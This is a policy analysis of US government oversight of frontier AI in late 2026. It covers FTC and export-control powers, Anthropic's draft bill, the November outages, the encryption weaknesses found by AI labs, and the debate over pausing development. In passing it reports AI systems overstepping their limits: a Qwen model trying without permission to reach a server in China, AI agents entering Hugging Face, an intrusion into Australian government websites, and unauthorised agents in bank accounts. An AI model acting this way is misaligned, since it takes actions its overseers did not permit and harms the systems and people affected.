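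Political control also gives a company a defence. Anthropic, which has quarrelled with Trump all year, could argue that the FTC was punishing it for its views. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in August 2025, when she blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An FTC case would better withstand this defence if the agency had published its standard beforehand and had also applied it to a developer on good terms with the White House.

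Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI developers that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The FTC could currently challenge an agreement among six developers to postpone their models more easily than it could force a single developer to postpone a dangerous model.

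### Export controls and the Defense Production Act

The June export controls had a greater practical effect than anything the FTC has done to an AI developer. Under export law, giving restricted technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. Anthropic shut its models down for everyone because it found the ban on foreigners too complicated to enforce (Cato Institute, 2026). A company planning a new release would face the same difficulty, so the Commerce Department could probably delay one without going to court.

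The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, objects that developers had no warning that officials might use export controls in this way and no public standard for what makes a model dangerous. Politico reported by 15 June, three days after the action, that the government might modify it, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Officials can impose and relax the controls quickly, whereas in an FTC case the government would have to present evidence to a judge and the company could respond.

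The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February, Hegseth threatened to use it in his dispute with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware notes that the law could theoretically have compelled the company to hand over its technology. The Act is mainly meant to make companies supply what the government needs. A president might try to delay a release by ordering a developer to put government work first, but a court could see that as a pretext. The Act is more useful for collecting information. Biden used it to make developers report their safety tests.

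| Power | What it could do to a planned release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(b), used by the FTC | Halt it by court order | The FTC must show a likely breach of consumer law |
| Export controls, used by the Commerce Department | Bar foreign nationals from the model, which may make any release impractical | Written to protect technology from foreigners, not to protect Americans from a model |
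| Defense Production Act, used by the president | Require government orders to come first; demand information | Designed to compel production |
| Federal purchasing rules | Deprive the developer of government customers | Leaves it free to sell to everyone else |

### The blocking procedure in Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, the day after the Force first met, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording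 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The procedure would solve one of the FTC's problems by letting government lawyers tell the judge directly that a model was dangerous, without having to find a misleading advertisement or describe the victims as consumers. It would also protect companies more than export controls do, because officials would need a judge's agreement.

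But the standard is very high. A model that helps someone design a dangerous virus could contribute to a catastrophe, but a judge might not call the risk imminent if the person would still need months of laboratory work. And a model that breaks into a hospital's network could do serious harm tomorrow without causing a catastrophe. So in the example of the failed tests, the government might lose under Anthropic's bill but still have an arguable unfairness case under Section 5. If the new procedure became the only way to block a model, the government could have less power over ordinary dangers than it has now.

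The bill would also leave the burden of proof on the government. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the arrangement works only if officials can get the evidence in time. Requiring companies to submit test results before release would do more to make a blocking power usable than slightly rewording the standard. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, also wants Congress to act. On the day Trump announced the Force, she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

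## November and early December 2026: outages, a training delay and cryptography findings

In the seven weeks after the Force's first meeting, Clayton, its chairman, testified to Congress about a run of technology failures, took over the White House cyber office, and spoke for the administration after OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. He did most of this as head of the intelligence agencies or as acting cyber director, and there is little record of the Force taking part.

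### The Force after 15 October

The Force reportedly met again in mid-November, when it urged agencies to limit companies' liability for incidents they report. Neither the Force nor PCAST appears to have published a draft or any findings by 5 December. This is not unusual for a group with a February deadline, and the committees may have been working in private. A White House official said Clayton's AI role had already brought him into close contact with the White House cyber office, the National Security Council and the NSA (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

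On 5 October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that the Force did not include CISA, which warns hospitals, utilities and local governments about flaws in their software. Such flaws caused much of the trouble in November.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). On 17 November, a system that NSA employees use to share classified information also went down. Clayton said there were no signs of a cyberattack (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026).

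He blamed the NSA's outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. In October, AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, and governments and companies shut down websites to fix them. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who traced the outage to the repairs. The network appeared to be running again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

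A fix can break a network because other programs depend on the software it changes. Engineers normally test a fix before installing it, which can take weeks. But once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it closes, and AI helps them do so faster. An agency therefore has to choose between leaving the flaw open and installing a fix it has barely tested. By Clayton's account, AI contributed to the NSA's outage even though no model misbehaved and no hacker used one.

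The explanation is plausible and has support from other sources, but Clayton was answering for an agency he oversees, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified network. On 18 November he told the House Homeland Security Committee that the outages appeared to have unrelated technical causes. He gave three television interviews the following Sunday. On CNN he told Americans to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as agencies and businesses modernised their systems. On ABC he again denied that a foreign government or a coordinated attack had caused the failures, and he declined to discuss reports that hackers had attacked the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

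Two days later, the New York Times reported that hackers had breached an unclassified system used by at least three intelligence agencies, including Clayton's office and the CIA (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*). The system searches public and commercial material for useful intelligence. Some of the newspaper's sources believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool released that year by a Chinese engineer. The FBI had warned that Artex could break into a network in under three hours. Investigators did not know who was responsible, though some early signs pointed to China.

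The breach does not contradict what Clayton said about the outages, because hackers can steal information from a system without interrupting it. But the public learned of the breach from a newspaper two days after the intelligence chief reassured them on television.

No AI developer is known to have warned the government of a danger related to the outages. The affected companies and agencies repaired their own systems, and Clayton explained the failures to the public. The Force has no documented role in the response, although Scott Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure.

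### Clayton's third post

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, left on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) collects conflicting accounts of the reason. Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller had pushed him out, and one said Cairncross lacked strong credentials in the field. Two other sources called the departure amicable.

Inquisitr and *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) both describe Miller as Trump's chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that post when Trump set up the Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. If the change is permanent, the February report will go to Miller instead of Wiles, who had quietly encouraged some oversight of AI.

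Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting cyber director, then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. Federal law generally prevents a nominee from filling the same post temporarily, so by 23 November Clayton had become acting director, with Davies as his senior adviser. She may have to wait for confirmation, since Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

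Clayton was now running the office that coordinates federal cyber policy, along with the intelligence agencies and the Force. This could reduce the rivalry between the cyber office and the Treasury that had slowed the government in the summer.

But the change also removed a second opinion from the Force's working group on the Accord, which Clayton and Cairncross had led jointly. The White House does not appear to have named anyone to replace Cairncross there. Clayton, who had been a doubtful choice for two demanding jobs, now had a third. Sabin (2026) noted in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that the upheaval came as threats from AI were growing.

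### Demands from Congress

On 17 November, two senators asked the Force to do much more about cyber defence. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, set out their case in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). They gave four examples:

- AI had found the PHP flaws, which CNN said could affect up to 70 per cent of websites.
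- Large American banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent the agent.
- A series of cyberattacks on companies and financial institutions in Japan had led to large leaks of data.
- In a test by the AI company Cohere, a Chinese model called Qwen had tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators acknowledged that this did not prove malicious intent.

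The senators wanted the Force to start a national "grand challenge" in which government, industry and researchers would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. NIST would measure how much the new tools shortened the time between discovering a serious flaw and effectively protecting against it. CISA would help spread the tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. The senators also asked for standards to keep defensive AI agents from exceeding their instructions, because agents that can repair software can also damage it.

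The choice of measure is sensible because, as the NSA's outage illustrated, finding flaws faster does not help much if organisations cannot fix them safely. The letter also asked the Force for a plan with assigned responsibilities, milestones and the money and powers needed to carry it out. The Force has no budget of its own for such a programme, and Clayton is not known to have replied publicly.

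Three days later, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting the models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American alternatives.

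This subject is part of Clayton's job, since the June memorandum put his office in charge of intelligence on foreign AI. The Force could also recommend banning the models from federal contracts without asking Congress for a new regulator, but no record shows that it contributed to the House report.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would reach systems that already exist. A ban on precursors has to cover some systems that are not yet superintelligent because it would otherwise come too late, but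 a broad list of traits could also ban useful products.

In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Amodei had described a similar danger in September. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

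Trump had become more cautious that month but was still far from supporting a ban. Even with a Democratic Senate, the bill would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. The bill's main effect on the Force may be indirect, because companies facing a possible ban have more reason to accept moderate rules.

### Anthropic delays training its next model

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

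He added that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after obtaining each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. This wait could matter more than the training delay. It addresses his fear that AI will speed up its own development and gives staff time to examine a model before it is used inside the company.

The six-week delay may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in model capabilities came from better algorithms. If so, a company that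 postpones a large training run by six weeks but keeps looking for better algorithms will lose less than six weeks of progress. Other developers were also free to continue their work.

Still, Michael Kratsios had said in September that a worried company could do what Amodei did. By acting alone, Anthropic also avoided the kind of agreement with competitors that customers had alleged in their antitrust suit.

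The Force has no documented part in the decision. Amodei set the terms, and Anthropic will judge when its security and filters are good enough. The Accord does not govern how long it should wait. Clayton, who had rejected a pause in September, does not appear to have commented on the delay.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve several of these problems. NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

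Ordinary computers may pose more of a threat to encryption than these plans assumed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now in use while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not identify the affected systems, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses.

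*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking to the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre about the problem since the summer. Google also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

These conversations began before the Force existed, so they can't be explained by its demand for immediate disclosure or the warning protocol assigned to Emil Michael. The companies already knew which officials would understand the problem. They also had less reason for embarrassment than OpenAI had over its intrusion into Australian government websites, which it took a month to report. A company that finds an old weakness in mathematics has done nothing wrong, so its prompt report is poor evidence that it would report its own failures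 as quickly.

The findings became public in a confusing week:

| Date | Who spoke | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its models had found a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | NSA | Operators of the most sensitive government networks should "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption |
| 2 December | White House cyber office, NSA and CISA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption, but there was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
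| 2 December | Eight technology companies | They supported the call for a faster move |
| 3 December | NIST | It remained confident in its standards |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had found the weaknesses and reported them to the government |

The attack that Anthropic published on 30 November concerned the new encryption, and independent cryptographers judged it impractical, while the secret findings concerned the old encryption. Anyone who confused the two could conclude that the old systems were failing and that their replacements were no safer. Rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption, added to the alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller,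 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch to the new encryption quickly.

The NSA led the government's public response. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency's guidance told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said much less. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST's only statement named no algorithms and was hard to find on its website. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian understood that experts who knew more had promised to keep it secret.

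This division of labour suits classified networks better than civilian ones. Banks, hospitals and website owners use civilian standards and need to know which systems to replace first. Officials have a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but when they don't explain a warning, these organisations have to guess.

Clayton's influence on the response is hard to separate from that of the agencies. When the three offices published their joint statement on 2 December, he was the acting head of the White House cyber office and oversaw the NSA as DNI. The NSA's version carries the three offices' names but not the Force's. On 5 December the White House circulated a statement from Clayton alongside the companies' own. He called cooperation between companies and government essential and reminded developers that they had promised in the Accord to act responsibly. By reporting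 their discoveries, the companies had done more than the Accord requires.

### The request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The request was several weeks old by then. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration more broadly, and writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

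Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, because a company's written record of a promising method of attack would be worth stealing. A pause would limit how much China could steal while organisations replaced their systems.

The companies announced no pause on 5 December. They argued that AI was advancing quickly and that laboratories outside the United States were also doing research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so stopping those attempts would leave defenders knowing less.

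The better course depends on how far ahead the American companies are. If foreign researchers are years behind, theft is the main danger and a pause would gain valuable time, but it would gain little if they are only months behind. The companies' plans suggest they don't expect a long lead. They had intended to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. They also accepted part of the NSA's case by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and keeping their methods secret.

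The NSA has a conflict of interest in such a decision because it both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes. A weakness known only to the agency and two companies would be useful for spying. But the NSA publicly encouraged everyone, including foreign governments, to abandon the vulnerable systems, which is evidence against the most cynical interpretation. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

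No official has cited a law that would have made the pause compulsory. The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. In 1981, a panel of academics convened at its request recommended that researchers submit cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. University researchers could refuse with little risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic have more at stake because the government can buy their products, test their models and restrict their exports. As of 7 December, the NSA was still considering limits on AI cryptography research, according to a Reuters report cited in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026).

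VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He also thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly helped Clayton become AI czar, though he quotes no official who gave that reason.

VandeHei names none of the models and does not explain what authority the government used. The June export controls on Anthropic account for two models at most. If he is right about the rest, developers have been holding back products at the request of an agency that has no published power to stop them. The NSA has the technical staff for this work, whereas the FTC does not and the Commerce Department's small testing centre barely does. But under such an arrangement, a developer has no public standard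 to meet and no judge to hear its objections, and customers may never learn that the government considered a model too dangerous to release.

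## Whether the Force turned administration policy toward risk

If the NSA has been holding back unreleased models, the administration is more cautious in private than Trump is on Truth Social. People disagree about whether the Force reflects that caution and marks a turn toward greater concern about risk, or continues the policy of 2025 under a new chairman. Safety advocates and some lawmakers think that studies and voluntary promises are replacing binding rules.

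### The case for a turn toward risk

In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. Less than three weeks later, Trump gave AI policy to an official whose daily work is dealing with threats. Trump's previous AI czar was an investor who had campaigned against state AI laws. The March framework for Congress had only one bullet point on frontier models, but Clayton must now write a report on AI's risks by a fixed date. Emil Michael must also design a way for developers to report breaches, which neither of the June documents required developers to do.

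On this view, it is unfair to complain that the Force has not yet regulated anyone. Officials need to know how often a danger occurs and how serious it is before they can sensibly regulate it, so a government starting to take AI risk seriously would begin by collecting reports. A president who still thought the warnings were a hoax would have no use for those reports. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, came closest to making this case officially when he rejected the charge that the administration was asleep at the wheel.

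Clayton's appointment is the weakest evidence that the Force turned administration policy toward risk. A security official may worry more than an investor about hackers and smugglers, but he may also worry more about China, which is Trump's main reason for developing AI faster. We can therefore infer from Clayton's background which risks he will notice, but not whether he would accept slower development to reduce them.

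### The case for continuity

Both admirers and critics of Trump's policy see the Force as a continuation of it. One admirer is Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) introduces her argument that the Force can strengthen national security. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Basu concluded that the Accord had made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures. The charter's bar on overregulation also suggests continuity.

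The strongest argument that the Force did not turn policy toward risk is that Trump has changed the people and the vocabulary but kept every important aim. He still wants to stay ahead of China without creating a new regulator or slowing down. The parts of the charter that deal with risk also have precedents. The Action Plan of July 2025, which was not widely seen as a turn toward risk, had already recommended that the government test frontier models for national security dangers and prepare for AI incidents.

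But this explains Trump's statements better than his officials' actions, since an administration that simply wanted to leave developers alone would not have used export controls against Anthropic in June.

### The case that the Force delays binding rules

The Force's harshest critics think its approach will take too long. AI models have already broken into other organisations' systems, and the heads of the companies that built them have asked for government action. Trump responded with a one-page pact and a 120-day study. If the study recommends a law, Congress will need months to pass it and agencies will need months more to apply it, while developers keep releasing new models. Stan points out that the Force has neither statutory authority nor a budget. Critics such as Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, expect little from self-regulation in the meantime.

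The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced eleven days earlier shows how different a binding policy could be. It would permanently ban superintelligence and have a Cabinet-level department police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Stan draws another contrast with the European Union, which ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in May. That comparison is a little too generous to Europe, because a treaty binds governments and applies to developers only through national law. The EU's AI Act is a better example, since it already requires developers to report serious incidents.

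However, the Force delayed binding rules only if they would otherwise have come sooner. Five days before Trump's announcement, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Those talks had already stalled, so the Force cannot have caused that. It also has not delayed the new reporting laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect before its report is due.

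The charge would be much stronger if the White House asked Congress or the states to wait for Clayton's findings, but no official is known to have done so. For now, the critics' claim that the Force has produced no binding rules is better supported than their claim that it has prevented any.

### Clayton's argument about being first

Clayton's main answer to people who want a slowdown is that "the risk of not being first is high". He told CNBC in September that other countries were continuing to develop AI. Of a pause, he said, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," as Duster reported. His argument has three steps:

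1. Other countries will go on building more powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. If they get ahead, Americans will be in greater danger from known and unknown adversaries.
3. A pause would let them get ahead.

The first step is plausible if America acts alone, but less certain if America and China could agree to slow down together, which is closer to what Sam Altman wanted. Trump ruled out working with Xi Jinping on AI governance, so nobody knows what China would have accepted or whether either country could have verified the other's compliance.

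The second step is most convincing for cyberattacks by foreign governments. American companies used Mythos to look for flaws in their software before rival countries had anything similar, and they could do this only because an American developer built such a model first. The benefit lasts only until others catch up, so organisations have to repair their systems before then. November's outage at the NSA showed how difficult hurried repairs can be. If defenders already know of more flaws than they can safely fix, a better model mainly adds to the backlog.

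A lead also makes theft more attractive. The company with the best model has the most to lose, because a foreign spy could wipe out years of advantage by copying it. The company needs security good enough to prevent this if it is to benefit from being first.

Criminals, however, will use any capable model they can get, American or Chinese. Whether they can get help from the best American model depends on its safeguards and on who has access to it. A lead might give scientists extra time to develop vaccines or detection methods for biological weapons, but a few months is little time to make and distribute them.

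Being first helps least against models that escape human control, because the leading developer meets each new kind of misbehaviour first and cannot learn from others' mistakes. The agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to one of the leading American AI companies, and a larger lead over China would not have kept them out.

Clayton could reply that someone will build these systems, and that American developers are more likely than their rivals to build them carefully. This is the best version of his argument, and Dario Amodei accepts something like it when he talks about winning safely. But the argument works only if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead to make its systems safer, and American developers cannot do that if the United States may never slow down for fear of losing its place.

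The third step depends on the length of the pause. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated in April that the American lead was roughly a year to eighteen months. If he is right, a six-week pause would use up about a tenth of the lead at most, and Anthropic's actual delay probably used up much less. A two-year halt could use up all of it. Clayton's argument is strong against a long pause by America alone, but it gives little reason to reject a short delay while a company fixes a known fault.

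### Kupor on winning and oversight

Scott Kupor has given the fullest official account of how the Force would combine competitiveness with oversight. He gave it in an interview with Curi that Axios published on 6 October 2026, two days after Trump's announcement and nine days before the Force first met.

Kupor objected to a detailed law because, he said, nobody yet knows enough about AI to write one that lasts. He preferred consultation and self-policing, and did not want the Force to produce a "Ph.D. dissertation". He said Trump's instructions were that nothing should hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path forward.

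He acknowledged that officials disagreed, since everything in Washington is political, but insisted there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the goal, which was that "we need to win". He also said the administration was obliged to show Americans that AI was good and to take their anxieties seriously.

Kupor treats winning as a fixed requirement and safety as something to achieve within it, although he presents the two as a balance. He may believe that they rarely conflict, as does Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said at the signing of the Accord that "safety is how trust is earned". That is often true, because a bank will not buy an AI agent that empties its customers' accounts. The difficult case is a model that customers want but that is dangerous to someone else, and Kupor did not say what he would do about it.

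Kupor's objection to static rules is also weaker against a duty to report incidents, because lawmakers could impose one without knowing in advance which tests or safeguards will work. The reports would give officials more of the knowledge that he says they lack.

Kupor joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz when it opened in 2009 and was a managing partner there before he became director of the Office of Personnel Management in July 2025. The firm has invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI, both of which signed the Accord. In 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on PCAST.

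The obvious objection is that Kupor is helping to decide how much oversight his former firm's investments will face. Federal ethics rules generally keep an official out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year, but Kupor's year ended before the Force existed. A separate law bars officials from working on matters that would affect investments they still own, so whether it restricts him depends on what he kept. Even if he sold everything, his friends and former colleagues would still be in the business, and he may have come to see regulation as investors do.

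Kupor does not appear to have answered this objection in public. Curi's article calls him "a Silicon Valley veteran" and reports no exchange about the firm. His defenders could point out that venture capitalists also finance small companies, which suffer when the largest developers write rules to suit themselves. Someone with Kupor's past might therefore be unusually alert to that kind of regulatory capture, but he would have less reason to notice the kind in which investors and developers together keep the rules weak.

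His record in government suggests that he regards close ties with industry as an advantage. In December 2025 he launched Tech Force to recruit 1,000 technologists. The Washington Stand's *New Trump 'Tech Force' to Recruit Silicon Valley Stars* (2025) lists Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the participating companies, and all three later signed the Accord. Some recruits would serve for about two years and then go back to the private sector. The government needs their skills, but recruits who expect to return to an industry may hesitate to antagonize companies in it.

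### Sacks and the frontier developers

David Sacks told the technology leaders in September that they needed nobody's permission to slow down, but in October Curi counted him among the officials wary of a slowdown. He could hold both positions if he objects mainly to forcing companies to slow down, which would also explain why he welcomed the Accord.

Such a policy works when a company's carelessness mainly harms the company itself. It works less well when the harm falls on a hospital or another company, because the developer keeps most of the profit from going faster while others bear part of the risk. Sacks has not explained why a company would slow down in that case.

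The developers are divided. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a rare agreement among the three rivals in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the Accord meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan. In late November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further than the Accord. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and to have safeguards ready before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

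Unlike a pause of fixed length, this proposal would let developers move on as soon as their safeguards were good enough, which would give them a reason to work on safeguards quickly. They would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence and who decides whether a safeguard is adequate. They would also face the same antitrust problem as every other plan for a joint slowdown. The Force would be a natural place to discuss a solution, but by 5 December it was not known to have offered one.

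Sceptics can reasonably ask how sincere the companies are about risk. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reported. The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's public offering until it could make "confident safety decisions" is somewhat better evidence, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. The pauses in training are stronger evidence, because they set the companies back against their rivals.

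### Policy before and after October

Trump's officials changed their language and their plans more than they changed any developer's legal obligations.

| | Before the Force | From 4 October to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Trump calls takeover fears a hoax; Kratsios considers existing powers sufficient | Clayton rejects a pause; the Force calls disclosure of incidents "not optional"; Trump says "we have to be a little bit careful" |
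| Tasks for officials | Build a cyber benchmark and a voluntary testing scheme | Report on AI's risks; design a reporting system; put the Accord into practice |
| Federal duties for frontier developers | No general duty to test models or report their misbehaviour | Still none |
| Action toward developers | Export controls on two Anthropic models; an FTC investigation | A request to pause cryptography research; reported plans to limit liability for companies that report incidents |

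The toughest action in the table dates from June, before the Force was formed. The Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models and the companies' talks with the NSA about encryption also predate it. This timing is evidence against dating the turn to Clayton's appointment.

### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Trump created the Force a month before the midterm elections, so he may have wanted to reassure voters, and polling gave him reason to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults polled on 24 to 28 September thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports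 from the same survey that only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, while 67 per cent disapproved.

Either party could also still win voters' trust on AI. Labow found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The gap between the parties was well within the poll's margin of error. A president in that position could hope to gain from a visible safety initiative, especially one whose difficult recommendations would arrive after the election.

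Kupor's interview is the best direct evidence that public opinion mattered. He described an obligation to take people's anxieties seriously and to persuade them that AI was good. That is a normal aim for a politician, and it doesn't show that the Force was only for display.

The Force's details fit voters' priorities rather badly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Trump nevertheless began his announcement with American leadership, and the Force sent the question of jobs to the Labor Department. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, would have found little in the Force to help him. If Trump designed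 the Force to win votes, he may have been thinking of Republicans, who cared more than Democrats about competition with China.

OpenAI's worst disclosures came in the same weeks as the election campaign. Either could have prompted Trump to act, and the timing doesn't show which did. AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before he signed the Accord, so its poll measured the public opinion he faced, not how voters responded to his initiatives. He made more cautious remarks in early December, a month after the vote, which counts slightly against a purely electoral explanation.

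### Evidence that favours one reading over another

The February deadline, Clayton's security background and the charter's call for a risk report are weak evidence that the Force turned policy toward risk, because all three are consistent with either a real change or a show of one. A better test is how officials act when caution conflicts with their other goals.

The request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research passes that test. It asked two leading American companies to stop work in a field where they were ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of never slowing down. But intelligence officials wanted the pause to protect the American lead, because China might steal the results. Trump could therefore approve of the request without sharing any of Amodei's fears about losing control of AI. The request also came through the NSA's existing contacts with the companies,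 and there is no known evidence that the Force decided to make it.

The demand for incident reports is more direct evidence about the Force. Nearly two months after its leaders called disclosure compulsory, they had not published a procedure for reporting incidents. Designing a workable system takes time, and the reported effort to limit companies' liability suggests that someone was working on one. But if the government had considered the matter urgent, it could have published a telephone number for reports within a day.

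The evidence therefore points to a narrower and earlier change than the Force's admirers describe. In the spring and summer of 2026, the administration began to treat AI as a cybersecurity danger and was sometimes willing to restrain American companies for that reason. The Force took over part of this work. Trump's policy on binding rules for developers and on the pace of development was the same in early December as it had been before he appointed Clayton.
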